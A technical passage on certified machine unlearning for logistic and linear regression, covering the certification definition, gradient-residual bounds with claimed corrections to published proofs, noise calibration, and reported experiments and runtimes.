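Rubinstein and Hopkins also say that Newton steps are rare in large-scale work because of the computation they require. Influence functions can reuse one inverse Hessian to explain thousands of predictions, whereas the Newton step needs a new one for every set of deleted rows. This argument applies when the inverse is stored. The recursion stores no inverse and starts afresh for each gradient difference G, so a correction takes the same amount of computation whether its batches come from the original data or the corrected data. A single column correction can therefore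 use the Newton step with no extra computation, provided the owner still has the rest of the rows.

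## What certified unlearning promises and how the error bound is proved

A Newton step leaves a small error in a logistic regression, and that error can reveal which data the owner meant to remove. Certified unlearning masks the error with random noise and comes with a proof that nobody can reliably tell the updated model from a retrained one. The proof requires an upper bound on the error, because the noise has to be large enough to mask it.

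### The definition

Guo and colleagues defined certified removal for deleted rows, and Warnecke and colleagues adapted the definition to corrected features and labels. Let A be a training algorithm that uses some randomness, so that A(D) has a probability distribution over possible models. Let U be the unlearning method, which receives the trained model, the original data and the corrected data. For any set T of models, write P_upd(T) for the probability that training on the original data and then updating gives a model in T, and P_ret(T) for the probability that retraining on the corrected data does. The method is ε-certified if

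e^(−ε) ≤ P_upd(T) / P_ret(T) ≤ e^ε

for every T and for all D and D′.

The relaxed version, (ε, δ)-certified unlearning, requires

P_upd(T) ≤ e^ε P_ret(T) + δ

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. The small δ makes room for rare models whose ratio exceeds e^ε. Gaussian noise needs this allowance, because the ratio between two slightly shifted Gaussian densities grows without limit in the tails.

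Suppose an auditor has a test for detecting models that were updated rather than retrained, and it wrongly flags 5% of retrained models. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the test can flag at most 5.5% of updated models, so it is nearly useless. If ε = 1 instead, it can flag up to 13.6%. Both the updated and the retrained models use the corrected data, so the definition gives no guarantee about information that remains in that data. The definition also requires the inequality to hold for every possible correction, which would take an enormous amount of noise. In practice, the certificate covers only corrections up to a size that the owner fixes before training.

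### Why nearly equal parameters are not enough

Updated parameters can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal the deleted data, so Guo and colleagues reject closeness alone as a requirement. Their example is a dataset with d rows and d features, in which row i has a 1 in feature i, zeros everywhere else, and the label i. In a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, weight i depends only on row i. It is non-zero if the row was in the training data and exactly zero if it was not. If an update meant to remove row i leaves weight i at 0.000001, the result is extremely close to retraining, but anyone who reads the parameters can see that row i was in the training data.

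The same thing can happen when a single cell changes. If a word occurs in only one email and the owner blanks that cell, the retrained weight for the word is zero. The first-order update leaves a fraction 1 − τλ of the old weight, and a nonzero weight shows that the word once occurred. Noise solves this by making the retrained weight random too. If that weight normally varies by 0.01 from one training run to the next, a leftover of 0.000001 reveals almost nothing.

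### What differential privacy covers

The definition closely resembles differential privacy, which compares two training runs with no unlearning in between:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(A(D) ∈ T) / P(A(D′) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one row. If a training algorithm satisfies this, then leaving the model alone is already certified unlearning for any one-row change. As Guo and colleagues put it, there is no need to remove data that the model never memorised. The converse fails. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training data and compares new cases with them, is not differentially private at all, but deleting a stored row removes it perfectly.

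Warnecke and colleagues also describe differential privacy as sufficient for certified unlearning, but the version they define covers the replacement of only one sample. Covering k changed rows means applying the inequality k times, so the factor grows to e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and 100 changed rows, it is already about 22,000. For a column with a value in every row, the guarantee is practically meaningless. Differential privacy is designed to hide what any one person contributed while preserving patterns that many rows share. A credit model's reliance on sex is such a pattern, and a differentially private model can still learn it in full.

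### The gradient residual

To measure the leftover error, both papers use the gradient residual, which is the gradient of the loss on the corrected data at the updated parameters. For a strongly convex loss it is zero only at the retrained model. It also limits how far away that model can be. If the curvature is at least μ everywhere, then

‖θ_new − θ′‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / μ

where θ′ is the retrained model and r the residual. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, use this inequality to decide when an update is accurate enough. A residual of 1 with μ = 1,000, for example, puts the parameters within 0.001 of the retrained ones.

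Noise enters through the term bᵀθ in the training loss, where b is a random vector that the owner draws before training. With this term included, the residual is

r = ∇L(θ_new; D′) + b

Moving r to the other side gives ∇L(θ_new; D′) + (b − r) = 0. The updated model is therefore the exact minimum of the corrected loss for the noise vector b − r. Retraining could have produced the very same model, from a slightly different random draw. Guo and colleagues choose a distribution for b under which two vectors no further apart than the largest possible residual have densities within a factor e^ε of each other, and conclude that the two distributions of models are just as close. (Both papers state the final theorem with the gradient of the loss without bᵀθ. At a model trained with noise that gradient is r − b, which is not small, so the theorem only makes sense with the noise term included.)

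Guo and colleagues' proof has a gap because it integrates over r as though r were independent of b, but r comes from a model trained with b. A small residual alone is not enough. For example, if an update ends by rounding every parameter to ten decimal places, its residual can be tiny for every b, but retraining almost never yields such round numbers, so the digits reveal which model was updated and which was retrained. A Newton step is smooth and involves no such rounding, but a complete proof would also have to limit how fast r changes with b, and neither paper does so. Shang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding fresh Gaussian noise to the finished model instead of perturbing the loss. They also note that adding enough noise can certify essentially any unlearning method but reduces accuracy. The usefulness of a certificate therefore depends on the size of the residual.

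### The premises

Theorem 1 of Warnecke and colleagues limits the residual after either update. It rests on these conditions:

- The loss on each row is convex and twice differentiable, and the regulariser is (λ/2)‖θ‖². The training loss then has curvature of at least λ in every direction. The authors name logistic regression and support vector machines as examples, but the usual loss of a support vector machine has a kink where no derivative exists, so only smoothed versions qualify.
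- Training reached the exact minimum. If it stopped early with some gradient g₀ left over, the second-order update does not correct for it, and g₀ reappears in the residual.
- Every row satisfies ‖x‖ ≤ 1, before and after the correction.
- At θ*, the gradient of one row's loss changes by at most γ_z per unit of change in the row.
- That gradient changes by at most γ per unit of change in the parameters, and the row's Hessian by at most γ″.

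Constants like the last three are called Lipschitz constants. For logistic regression, γ = 1/4 and γ″ = 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096, although Guo and colleagues use the looser value 1/4 for γ″ too. The remaining constant, γ_z, is at most 1 + ‖θ*‖/4. It depends on the trained parameters, and through them on b, but the owner has to choose the noise before knowing either.

The size of the correction enters through |Z| and through M, the sum over the changed features of the largest change in each. No row moves further than M. At the old parameters the gradient on the corrected data is the gradient difference G. Adding up the changed rows gives

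‖G‖ ≤ γ_z M |Z|

This is also the bound on the residual if the owner does not update the model, so any update has to improve on it.

Warnecke and colleagues expect M to help, because with many features and ‖x‖ ≤ 1 each entry should be far below 1. This is true of dense rows, but in word-count data an email can consist of a single word, whose entry may equal 1 after scaling. If 100 word columns that each contain such a row are revoked, M is 100, although no row moves by more than 1. The bound remains valid if M is replaced with the length of the largest change to any one row, which in this case lowers the second-order bound by a factor of 10,000.

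### The first-order bound

For the first-order update, the theorem gives

‖r‖ ≤ (1 + τγn) γ_z M |Z|

The right-hand side grows with the unlearning rate τ. At τ = 0 it equals the bound for leaving the model unchanged, and at τ = 1/(γn), the order of magnitude that Warnecke and colleagues recommend, it is twice that. As it stands, this bound therefore cannot certify that the first-order update improved the model.

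The weakness comes from one step in the proof. The residual after the update is exactly

r = (I − τH̄) G

where H̄ is the corrected-data Hessian averaged along the step. Warnecke and colleagues replace the length of I − τH̄ with 1 + τγn, which treats the subtraction as if it were an addition. (The largest eigenvalue of H̄ can also reach γn + λ, since the regulariser adds curvature, and their proof leaves out the λ.)

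Strong convexity gives a better result. All eigenvalues of H̄ lie between λ and γn + λ, so for any positive τ up to 1/(γn + λ), every eigenvalue of I − τH̄ lies between 0 and 1 − τλ. Hence

‖r‖ ≤ (1 − τλ) ‖G‖ ≤ (1 − τλ) γ_z M |Z|

The update now provably shrinks the residual. The best guaranteed factor, at τ = 2/(γn + 2λ), is γn/(γn + 2λ).

How much this helps depends on the regularisation strength λ. For a logistic regression on 50,000 rows with λ = 5,000, one step removes at least 44% of the residual. With λ = 1, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.016%, and it would take more than 4,000 steps to guarantee halving the residual. Each step after the first also needs a gradient over all the rows. The first-order update may do far better on real data, but a certified bound must hold in the worst case.

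### The second-order bound and its missing factor

For the second-order update, the printed bound is

‖r‖ ≤ γ_z² γ″ M² |Z|² / λ²

The proof follows the one that Guo and colleagues gave for deleted rows. Write H′ for the Hessian on the corrected data at θ*, and let the update be the Newton step −H′⁻¹G. By Taylor's theorem, the gradient after the step is

r = G − H′_η H′⁻¹ G = (H′ − H′_η) H′⁻¹ G

where H′_η is the same Hessian at some point between the old and the new parameters. The residual therefore comes entirely from the change in curvature along the step. Taking lengths,

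‖r‖ ≤ ‖H′ − H′_η‖ · ‖H′⁻¹‖ · ‖G‖

The middle factor is at most 1/λ, and ‖G‖ is at most γ_z M |Z|. The regulariser contributes equally to both Hessians and cancels, so their difference is a sum over the rows of D′. The step has length at most ‖G‖/λ, so each row contributes at most γ″‖G‖/λ.

Warnecke and colleagues write the sum over all n rows of D′, but in the next line they multiply the contribution of one row by |Z|, the number of changed points, instead of n. Unchanged rows also contribute, because their curvature depends on the parameters, and the parameters have moved. Warnecke and colleagues then drop this |Z| when they combine the three factors, so they print |Z|² in the final bound where their own inequalities would give |Z|³. The version published at NDSS has the same theorem and the same two mistakes in its appendix.

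With all n rows counted, the bound becomes

‖r‖ ≤ n γ_z² γ″ M² |Z|² / λ²

(Strictly speaking, a gradient is a vector, and a single intermediate point need not work for all its entries at once. Averaging the Hessian along the whole step repairs this and even halves the bound. The figures below leave out that factor of one half.)

### A check on 1,000 identical rows

A hand calculation, which is not in either paper, shows that the factor n is necessary. It uses 1,000 logistic examples, all with x = 1 and y = 1, and λ = 1,000. The trained weight satisfies θ = 1/(1 + e^θ), so θ* ≈ 0.401. Changing one x from 1 to 0 gives a gradient difference G of 0.401 and a corrected Hessian of about 1,240.

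| Update | Gradient residual |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| First-order, τ = 1/1,250 | 0.0032 |
| Second-order, original-data Hessian | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Newton step | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Here |Z| = M = 1, γ_z ≈ 0.70 and γ″ ≈ 0.096, so the printed bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The Newton step's actual residual is more than 50 times larger. Even with the looser constants γ_z = 1.1 and γ″ = 1/4, the printed formula gives 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is still too small by a factor of eight. The corrected bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well above the actual residual.

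The update with the original-data Hessian exceeds even the corrected bound. Its residual contains an additional term, −CH⁻¹G, where C is the change in the Hessian caused by the correction itself. A bound for this version of the update therefore needs a second part:

‖r‖ ≤ ‖C‖ ‖G‖ / λ + n γ″ ‖G‖² / λ²

For a quadratic loss, γ″ is zero, so only the first part remains. It accounts for the whole error in the ridge example, where using the original-data Hessian gave a weight of 4.20 instead of 0.891. Once corrected, Theorem 1 therefore applies to the Newton step but not to the update that Warnecke and colleagues derive in the body of their paper.

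### From one row to a whole column

The bound of Guo and colleagues for deleting one row contains the missing factor, although their notation hides it. They write the regulariser as (λ₀n/2)‖θ‖², so that their constant λ₀ is the regularisation per row and λ = nλ₀. Their bound is

‖r‖ ≤ 4γ″C₀² / (λ₀²(n − 1))

where C₀ is the largest gradient that one row can have, equal to 1 for logistic regression. Substituting λ₀ = λ/n turns this into roughly 4nγ″C₀²/λ². It has the same form as the corrected bound with |Z| = 1, with 2C₀ in the place of γ_z M. For a batch of k deleted rows they obtain 4γ″k²C₀²/(λ₀²(n − k)), which again grows with the square of the number of rows.

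The per-row notation also makes it easier to see what happens as a correction spreads. The table leaves out the common factor γ_z²γ″M²/λ₀².

| Changed points | Printed bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n² | 1/n |
| 1% of the rows | 1/10,000 | n/10,000 |
| All rows | 1 | n |

The residual from unlearning one row shrinks as the dataset grows, which is why certified deletion works well on large datasets, but the residual from unlearning a whole column grows in proportion to the number of rows, n. The printed bound implies that the column residual stays constant as n grows, so an owner who relied on that bound for 50,000 rows could add only 1/50,000 of the noise needed.

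When every row changes, the bound without the update also grows in proportion to n, so the bound after the update is useful only if it is smaller than γ_z M n. The ratio of the bound after the update to the bound without it is γ″γ_z M/λ₀², which does not depend on n, so more data does not help. With γ_z = M = 1 and γ″ ≈ 0.1, the regularisation per row, λ₀, must exceed about 0.3 before the theorem certifies any improvement. At λ₀ = 0.0001, the bound after the update is ten million times the bound without it.

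These are worst-case figures, and the actual residual can be much smaller. Guo and colleagues also derived a bound that uses the step the owner actually took. It follows from writing the Hessian as XᵀSX plus the regulariser, where S is a diagonal matrix with one curvature value per row. Their derivation carries over to changed columns if one uses the corrected data matrix X′ and the Newton step Δ:

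‖r‖ ≤ γ″ ‖X′‖ ‖Δ‖ ‖X′Δ‖

In the example with 1,000 rows, this gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, about four times the true residual. When Guo and colleagues deleted handwritten digits from a classifier that separates 3s from 8s, the worst-case bound was several orders of magnitude above the data-dependent bound, which was well above the true residual.

### A bound made for whole columns

Kose, Mateos and Shen (2025), in *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs*, set out to avoid this growth. They want to make a trained model fairer by removing the features most strongly correlated with a sensitive attribute, which means changing every row. Their main setting is a graph, such as a social network, where each person's features are first averaged with those of their neighbours. Without the averaging, the result applies to ordinary tables. For a Newton step that removes k of d features from all n rows, they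 state that with high probability

‖r‖ ≤ (γ″/n) · [(2c√d + c₁√((d − k)n)) / (λ₀√d)]²

where c limits the gradient of one row and c₁ limits the slope of the loss with respect to the model's weighted sum. Both are 1 for logistic regression. As n increases, the right-hand side settles at γ″c₁²(d − k)/(dλ₀²) and stops growing. If correct, this would be a great improvement on a bound proportional to n.

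The proof begins like the others and needs an upper bound on ‖G‖. For the residual not to grow with n, ‖G‖ can grow no faster than √n. Kose and colleagues split G into three sums over the rows and treat each separately.

For two of the sums, the proof uses the fact that the gradient is zero at the trained model to conclude that a sum of n terms, each no larger than c, has length at most c. This bound is missing a factor of n, which the proof drops between two lines. The stated objective adds the regulariser once per row, so the zero-gradient condition gives a length of nλ₀‖θ*‖, and the correct bound is nc.

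The √n comes from the third sum, which multiplies each row's kept features by the slope of the loss after the removal. Kose and colleagues assume that the features are normally distributed with mean zero and treat the slopes as fixed numbers, so positive and negative terms largely cancel, as in a random walk. But each row's slope depends on that row's features and label. If the model now underestimates the label whenever a kept feature is high, the terms all have the same sign and their sum grows like n.

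Least squares shows when this happens. The part of G that belongs to a kept column is then exactly

−(weight of the removed column) × (inner product of the removed and the kept column)

The inner product does grow only like √n when the columns are uncorrelated, but it grows like n when they are correlated, because some of the removed column's weight should shift to the kept column and every row contributes to that shift. Proxies for a sensitive attribute are correlated with it by definition, so the cancellation fails in the application Kose and colleagues intend.

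An extreme case makes the failure visible. Give a logistic regression two identical columns, with rows (1, 1)/√2 labelled +1 and rows −(1, 1)/√2 labelled −1, and set λ₀ = 0.1. Train it, set the second column to zero and take one Newton step. The stated bound, with their value γ″ = 1/4, compares with the actual residual as follows:

| Rows | Actual residual | Stated bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 14.8 |
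| 10,000 | 37 | 13.2 |
| 100,000 | 373 | 12.7 |

The residual overtakes the bound somewhere below 4,000 rows, and the gap widens steadily as rows are added. The bound also fails when the features are normally distributed and the labels depend on them, because the slopes still line up with the features and the sum still grows like n. So the failure isn't caused by these features taking only two values, although that does violate the assumption of a normal distribution.

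The update works well here, cutting the residual from about 1,540 to 37 with 10,000 rows. Kose and colleagues likewise found that it closely matched retraining on four datasets and ran 12 to 23 times faster. They set λ₀ to 10, which keeps all the weights near zero, so their experiments support using the Newton step to remove columns from strongly regularised models. The noise needed for a certificate should still be set using a bound that grows with n. An inequality in their proof, from before the faulty steps, gives a valid bound of about 5,900 for the case with 10,000 rows, nearly 160 times the true value.

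### Corrected labels

Theorem 1 describes changes to features only, even though the method also covers labels. For logistic regression the missing case is short. With labels +1 and −1, the gradient of one row's loss is

(σ(yθᵀx) − 1) y x

with σ as before. Flipping the label changes the gradient to σ(yθᵀx) y x. The difference is y x, where y is the original label, and the parameters have dropped out completely. Each flipped label therefore adds a vector of length at most 1 to G, which gives

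‖G‖ ≤ |Z|  and  ‖r‖ ≤ n γ″ |Z|² / λ²

Unlike the bound for features, this one contains neither γ_z nor M, so it doesn't depend on the trained model, and an owner can calculate it before training. It also holds for either version of the second-order update, because flipping labels doesn't change the Hessian. If one label flips in the example with 1,000 identical rows, the residual after the update is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the bound is 9.6 × 10⁻⁵.

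With more than two classes, the usual loss behaves almost the same way. Changing a label changes the gradient by at most √2 instead of 1, and the Hessian still does not depend on the label.

Suppose a mail provider has 50,000 messages and must correct 500 labels. Without an update, the residual is at most 500. With λ = 5,000, the update lowers this bound to about 48. With λ = 500, it raises the bound to about 4,800, so the certificate would require more noise with the update than without it. The bounds with and without the update are equal near λ = 1,550.

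‖G‖ also depends on how the errors arose. If people mislabelled messages at random in both directions, the vectors y x partly cancel, and ‖G‖ is much smaller than |Z|. If someone marked hundreds of similar legitimate messages as spam, the vectors all point in roughly the same direction, and ‖G‖ can come close to the limit.

### Measuring the residual instead

An owner who still has all the rows can simply compute the residual after the update, with one pass over the corrected data. Together with the inequality ‖θ_new − θ′‖ ≤ ‖r‖/μ, this gives a limit on the distance to the retrained model that depends on no Lipschitz constants. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) takes this approach for models whose retrained parameters solve a linear system Hθ = B. Given an approximate inverse P of H, the distance from the updated parameters to the exact solution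 is at most

‖P(B − Hθ_new)‖ / (1 − ‖I − PH‖)

provided that ‖I − PH‖ is below 1. Everything in this formula comes from the model about to be released, so a loose worst-case constant cannot inflate it.

If the measured residual is too large, the owner can take another Newton step from the new parameters. The corrected argument bounds the new residual by nγ″(‖r‖/λ)², so the error falls very quickly once it is small. In the example with two identical columns and 10,000 rows, a second step lowers the residual from 37 to about 0.06. Warnecke and colleagues instead propose splitting the changes into T portions and updating after each. Since the bound grows with the square of the number of changed points, T equal portions reduce the total bound by a factor of T. Repeating the full step usually works better for the same number of Hessians.

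Shang and colleagues worked out how many Newton steps are enough when rows are deleted from a dataset one at a time and the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of rows. One step per deletion is enough if the owner may keep an unpublished copy of the model without noise and certifies each release separately. Three are needed if the owner keeps only the noisy published model and certifies the whole sequence of releases together. These counts do not carry over to removing a column, which can start far from its target, whereas each of these row deletions starts close. The stopping rule does carry over, so the owner can check the gradient after every step and continue until it is small enough.

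Measuring the residual has two drawbacks. It requires the complete corrected dataset, but the update was supposed to help owners who no longer have one. Also, when noise is added to the training loss, the owner must choose the amount before the first correction arrives. If the measured residual later turns out to be too large for that amount of noise, the owner has to retrain.

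## The noise the guarantee needs and what it costs on linear models

The amount of noise in the training loss depends on β, the largest gradient residual that a later correction may leave. If a correction leaves more than β, the certificate no longer holds, but a larger β means more noise and worse predictions.

### What a small residual reveals

Guo and colleagues warn that the direction of the residual can reveal the data the owner meant to remove. Suppose a mail provider corrects the label of one email but does not update its logistic regression. The gradient on the corrected data then equals the email's word counts, up to sign. A first-order update with a low unlearning rate shortens this vector but barely changes its direction. Anyone who has the parameters and the corrected data can compute the residual, compare its direction with each email's word counts, and find the email whose label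 changed, however short the residual is.

With the noise term bᵀθ in the training loss, the same calculation gives r − b, where r is the residual. An outsider who doesn't know b can't separate the two, provided that b varies much more than r could. In their Theorem 3, Guo and colleagues give two ways of drawing b for a model with d weights:

- **Laplace noise.** The density of b is proportional to e^(−(ε/β)‖b‖). Two vectors at most β apart differ in length by at most β, so their densities differ by at most a factor e^ε, and δ is zero. In practice one draws a random direction and a length that averages dβ/ε.
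- **Gaussian noise.** Each entry of b comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = cβ/ε, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

Warnecke and colleagues adopt the theorem but call σ a variance, although the proof works only if σ is the standard deviation. When σ is well above 1, treating it as a variance would give far too little noise.

### Calibrating the noise

In their certified experiments, Warnecke and colleagues set ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. This gives c = √(2 ln 150) ≈ 3.17 and σ ≈ 32β, so each entry of the noise vector is typically about 32 times as large as the whole residual may be. The length of the vector also grows with the number of weights. For the four datasets in those experiments, the typical length of b, in multiples of β, would be:

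| Data | Weights | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 90 | 80 |
| Census | 81 | 285 | 810 |
| Android malware | 2,081 | 1,440 | 20,800 |
| Spam | 4,902 | 2,220 | 49,000 |

The length of the Gaussian noise vector grows with √d and that of the Laplace noise vector with d, where d is the number of weights. With eight weights, the two are about equally long, and Laplace noise has the advantage of δ = 0. With 4,902 weights, the Laplace noise vector is 22 times longer than the Gaussian one.

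The formula for c is convenient but loose. For two Gaussian distributions with standard deviation σ and means β apart, the exact relation is

δ = Φ(β/2σ − εσ/β) − e^ε Φ(−β/2σ − εσ/β)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With σ = 32β and ε = 0.1, the actual δ is about 0.000007 instead of 0.01. To get δ = 0.01, σ ≈ 9.5β is enough, so the exact formula would cut the noise in these experiments by more than two thirds without weakening the stated guarantee.

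### What the noise does to predictions

The length of b overstates the harm to any single prediction, because most of a random vector in 4,902 dimensions is perpendicular to any given email's feature vector x. The noise moves the trained parameters by about −H⁻¹b, where H is the Hessian, so it shifts the score θᵀx by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖H⁻¹x‖. If x has length at most 1, this standard deviation is at most σ/λ, regardless of the number of weights.

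The amount of curvature the data provide matters more. In a dense table, nearly every row adds curvature to every column, so the noise can move the weights only slightly. A word that occurs in five emails gets almost all its curvature from the regulariser, so the noise can move its weight by nearly the full σ/λ.

For the mail provider with 500 wrong labels among 50,000 messages and λ = 5,000, the residual bound was 500 without an update and about 48 with the second-order update. Without the update, σ must be about 15,800, which can shift scores by about 3.2. The update reduces this shift to about 0.3. Before noise is added, no score in a model this strongly regularised can exceed about 1.7, because multiplying the zero-gradient condition by θ* gives λ‖θ*‖² ≤ 0.28n. Noise of 3.2 would therefore overwhelm the predictions, whereas 0.3 would mostly change borderline cases.

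### Experiments on four datasets

Warnecke and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 33,716 emails, 49,226 Android apps, census records of 48,842 people and medical records of 768 patients, using 80% of each for training and the rest for testing. On the spam and malware data they revoked whole columns, chosen from those for personal names in the emails and web addresses in the apps. On the census and diabetes data they set selected values to 0. They averaged the results over 100 random combinations of features.

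They compared both updates with retraining, sharding, and fine-tuning, which here means one more pass of gradient descent over the corrected data. A fourth baseline kept the noisy model without any update, relying on differential privacy alone.

The second-order update left residuals about ten times smaller than the other approximate methods did on the spam, malware and diabetes data. Its test loss also followed the retrained model's most closely. The other methods had no consistent ranking.

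For the accuracy test, the team increased the noise along with the number of changed features. The second-order update stayed close to retraining up to about 60 features, while most other methods lost accuracy at 20 or fewer. Sharding nearly matched retraining on the two small datasets, census and diabetes, but did worst on the spam and malware data, where its majority vote was unstable. All certified models lost accuracy as the corrections grew, moderately on the small datasets and steeply on the other two.

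Most of this loss comes from the noise that the certificate requires rather than from the updates themselves. When Warnecke and colleagues left out the noise term and corrected 120 features, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on every dataset.

The contrast between small and large tables is less informative than it looks, because "60 features" means different things in them. The diabetes data have only eight columns, so 60 or 100 changed features there must be individual values. The gradient counts also suggest this. For 100 features, the first-order update, which uses only the changed points, needed about 100 gradients on the census and diabetes data, 11,000 on the spam data and 15,000 on the malware data. The census test therefore changed well under 1% of the rows. It shows that a few scattered corrections can be certified with a moderate loss of accuracy, but it is not evidence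 about removing the sex column from a census model.

Even on the spam data, 60 columns are about 1% of the total, and personal names are probably less useful to a spam filter than many other words. Removing a column that the model relies on heavily would leave a larger residual and require more noise.

### Where the residual bound came from

The certificates in these experiments are weaker than their stated ε and δ. Warnecke and colleagues estimated β from 100 sampled combinations of features instead of calculating it from their theorem. The definition of certified unlearning requires a worst-case bound, which a sample cannot give.

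If the noise was calibrated to the largest of the 100 residuals, the chance that another random combination exceeds it is about 1 in 101, which is about the whole allowance δ = 0.01. An average would be exceeded far more often. Real requests also aren't random draws, since an owner may want to remove a column because it has a strong influence. The proved worst-case bound is so loose for whole columns that using it would probably have required far more noise, so the reported accuracies come from an optimistic calibration.

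None of the certified experiments corrects labels, although the bound for labels in logistic regression is the easiest to use. Warnecke and colleagues tested label corrections only in neural networks, where their certificate does not apply.

### Runtimes

The average times for correcting 100 features were:

| Method | Spam | Malware | Census | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.52 s | 6.82 s | 2.94 s | 6.71 ms |
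| Sharding, 5 shards | 0.56 s | 1.51 s | 1.65 s | 29.55 ms |
| Fine-tuning | 0.80 s | 1.03 s | 0.09 s | 0.60 ms |
| First-order update | 0.04 s | 0.02 s | 4.87 ms | 0.10 ms |
| Second-order update | 5.42 s | 0.63 s | 0.03 s | 0.23 ms |

Several of the speed-ups that Warnecke and colleagues report do not match these times. For the malware data, they report 2× for sharding and 90× for the first-order update, but the times imply 4.5× and about 340×. They also give the first-order time for the spam data as 0.04 milliseconds, but only 0.04 seconds fits the stated speed-up of 38×.

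Retraining took less than seven seconds on every dataset, and a model retrained on the corrected data needs no noise to hide the original values. For linear models of this size, an owner who still has the data would give up accuracy to save a few seconds by using a certified update instead. Certified updates are also of limited use to an owner who has lost the data, because the second-order update needs the corrected rows for its Hessian. They make more sense when the model is larger or when requests arrive constantly.

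### Repeated corrections and the noise budget

Guo and colleagues designed their method for a stream of deletion requests. The owner picks σ once, which allows a total residual of up to σε/c. After each deletion, the owner adds a bound on the new residual to a running total and retrains when the total exceeds σε/c. The data-dependent bound allows far more deletions before retraining than the worst-case bound does.

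One test of this approach used a million photographs of ten kinds of scenes and a linear classifier on top of an image network pretrained on public pictures. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, a model that could handle more than 10,000 deletions before retraining had an accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model. A deletion took 0.48 seconds, while retraining took 124 seconds. Stronger regularisation also allows more deletions before retraining, but too much regularisation itself lowers accuracy.

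The same calculation applies to corrections, and small batches use less of the budget per label. For the mail provider with λ = 5,000, correcting 500 labels in one step uses up a budget of 48. A batch of 100 labels has a bound of only 1.9, so the same budget covers 25 such batches, or 2,500 labels, but this requires computing 25 Hessians. When Warnecke and colleagues split a correction of 100 features into ten steps, the residual fell sharply, especially on the census and diabetes data. Accuracy improved only slightly, and the second-order update took ten times as long.

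Residuals add up in this scheme because each update uses only the gradients of the points being changed, so the error left by earlier updates stays in the model. The Newton steps of Shang and colleagues use the gradient over all the remaining rows. Each step therefore also corrects most of the error left by earlier steps, but it requires one more pass over the data.

A certificate for a single updated model also does not cover outsiders who have seen the earlier version. Both versions contain the same noise vector b, so subtracting the old parameters from the new ones gives the update itself, −H⁻¹G, where G is the gradient difference of the changed points, with no separate noise to hide it. This hardly matters when a sex column is revoked, because the change is no secret, but it matters a great deal when the owner has overwritten somebody's credit card number.

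In the method of Shang and colleagues, guaranteeing T releases jointly takes √T times as much noise as guaranteeing one at the same accuracy, so 100 releases take ten times as much. If the owner may keep only the published model, its noise also enters the starting point of the next update. Joint coverage and this restriction each add a Newton step per deletion. The results are for deleted rows, and the guaranteed sequence begins with the first updated model, so the guarantee does not hold against someone who also kept the original model.

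### When there are about as many weights as rows

The spam data have 4,902 columns for about 27,000 training emails, and many datasets have even fewer rows per column. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, studied certified deletion when the number of weights p grows in proportion to the number of rows n. They concluded that one Newton step is not enough, even for deleting one row, but that two steps are.

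Zou and colleagues add Laplace noise of length about pρ/ε to the finished model, where ρ is the distance between the updated and the retrained parameters. In their setting, each data row has a length of about 1 spread over p entries, so the noise shifts a typical score by √p ρ/ε. After one Newton step, ρ shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, so if p is proportional to n, the shift does not shrink as n grows. After two steps, ρ is at most of order 1/n, and the shift shrinks to zero as n grows.

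Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), three of them from that team, reached a different conclusion a few months later. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* proved that one Newton step suffices if the noise is Gaussian. The noise vector's length is only about √p ρ/ε, so it shifts a score by about ρ/ε, which shrinks like 1/√n. They confirmed this in simulations of logistic regression with equal numbers of rows and weights, from 500 to 5,000 of each. The prediction error due to unlearning fell roughly like 1/√p with Gaussian noise and stayed flat with Laplace noise.

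The two results are compatible because they use different definitions. Zou and colleagues keep the strict factor e^ε with no allowance δ. Pandey and colleagues instead require that telling an updated model from a retrained one be at least as hard as telling a standard normal distribution from one shifted by ε. At ε = 0.75, the value in most of their simulations, a test that wrongly flags 5% of retrained models could flag up to 18.5% of updated ones under their definition, but at most 10.6% under the strict one. Part of the improvement at a given ε therefore comes from a weaker guarantee, though the difference in how the error scales with p is real.

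The practical lesson for column corrections is to use Gaussian noise. The theorems do not carry over because they cover only deleted rows, and only a few at a time. Zou and colleagues show that two steps are enough for a fixed number of deletions. If the number grows with n, their formula requires more than two steps once it reaches about n^(1/7). The one-step result of Pandey and colleagues requires the number to stay well below n^(1/4). For 27,000 emails, n^(1/7) is about 4 and n^(1/4) is about 13.

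### Fitting the noise to the data or to the request

Most certificates use noise sized for the worst possible dataset. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, argue that unlearning does not need this. Differential privacy has to hide which of two datasets the owner used, and a noise level that depends on the data could reveal which one it was. In unlearning, the updated and retrained models share the same retained rows. The owner can compute the noise level from those rows in both cases, so the level reveals nothing about the deleted rows.

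The retain sensitivity is the largest change in the output that any deleted set of a given size could have caused, with the retained rows held fixed. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε times this sensitivity is enough for a certificate. Suppose an office publishes the median of 1,001 retained salaries between 0 and 1 million, and the salaries on either side of the median are each 50 away from it. One deleted salary could have shifted the median by at most 25, while noise for the worst possible dataset has to cover a shift of 500,000.

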